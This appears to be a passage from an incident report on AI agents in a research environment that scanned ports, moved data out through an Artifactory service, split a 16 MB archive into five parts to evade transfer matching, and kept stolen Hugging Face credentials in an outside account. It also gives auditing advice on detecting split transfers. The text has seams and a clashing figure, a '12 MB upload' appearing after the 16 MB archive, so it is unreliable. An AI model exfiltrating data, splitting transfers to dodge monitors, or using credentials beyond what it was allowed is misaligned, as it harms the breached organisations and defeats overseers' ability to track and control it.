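Large transfers are easier to follow through such a service. One agent used Artifactory to download a 731 MB file. An auditor could look for about 731 MB arriving at Artifactory and a similar amount leaving for one agent's machine soon afterwards. Matching individual transfers fails if someone splits the data, as another agent did when it uploaded a 16 MB archive in five parts. Adding up everything sent to each destination over several hours would help detect split transfers.

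A network alert had come much earlier, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning for open ports. Responders traced the activity to a security evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The alert that led to the full investigation, on 19 July, was about unusual calls to an identity service, which responders wouldn't have recognised from a flow log.

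OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside account. An auditor of the 12 MB upload could likewise ask the operator of 203.0.113.5 whether the file arrived, and under what name.
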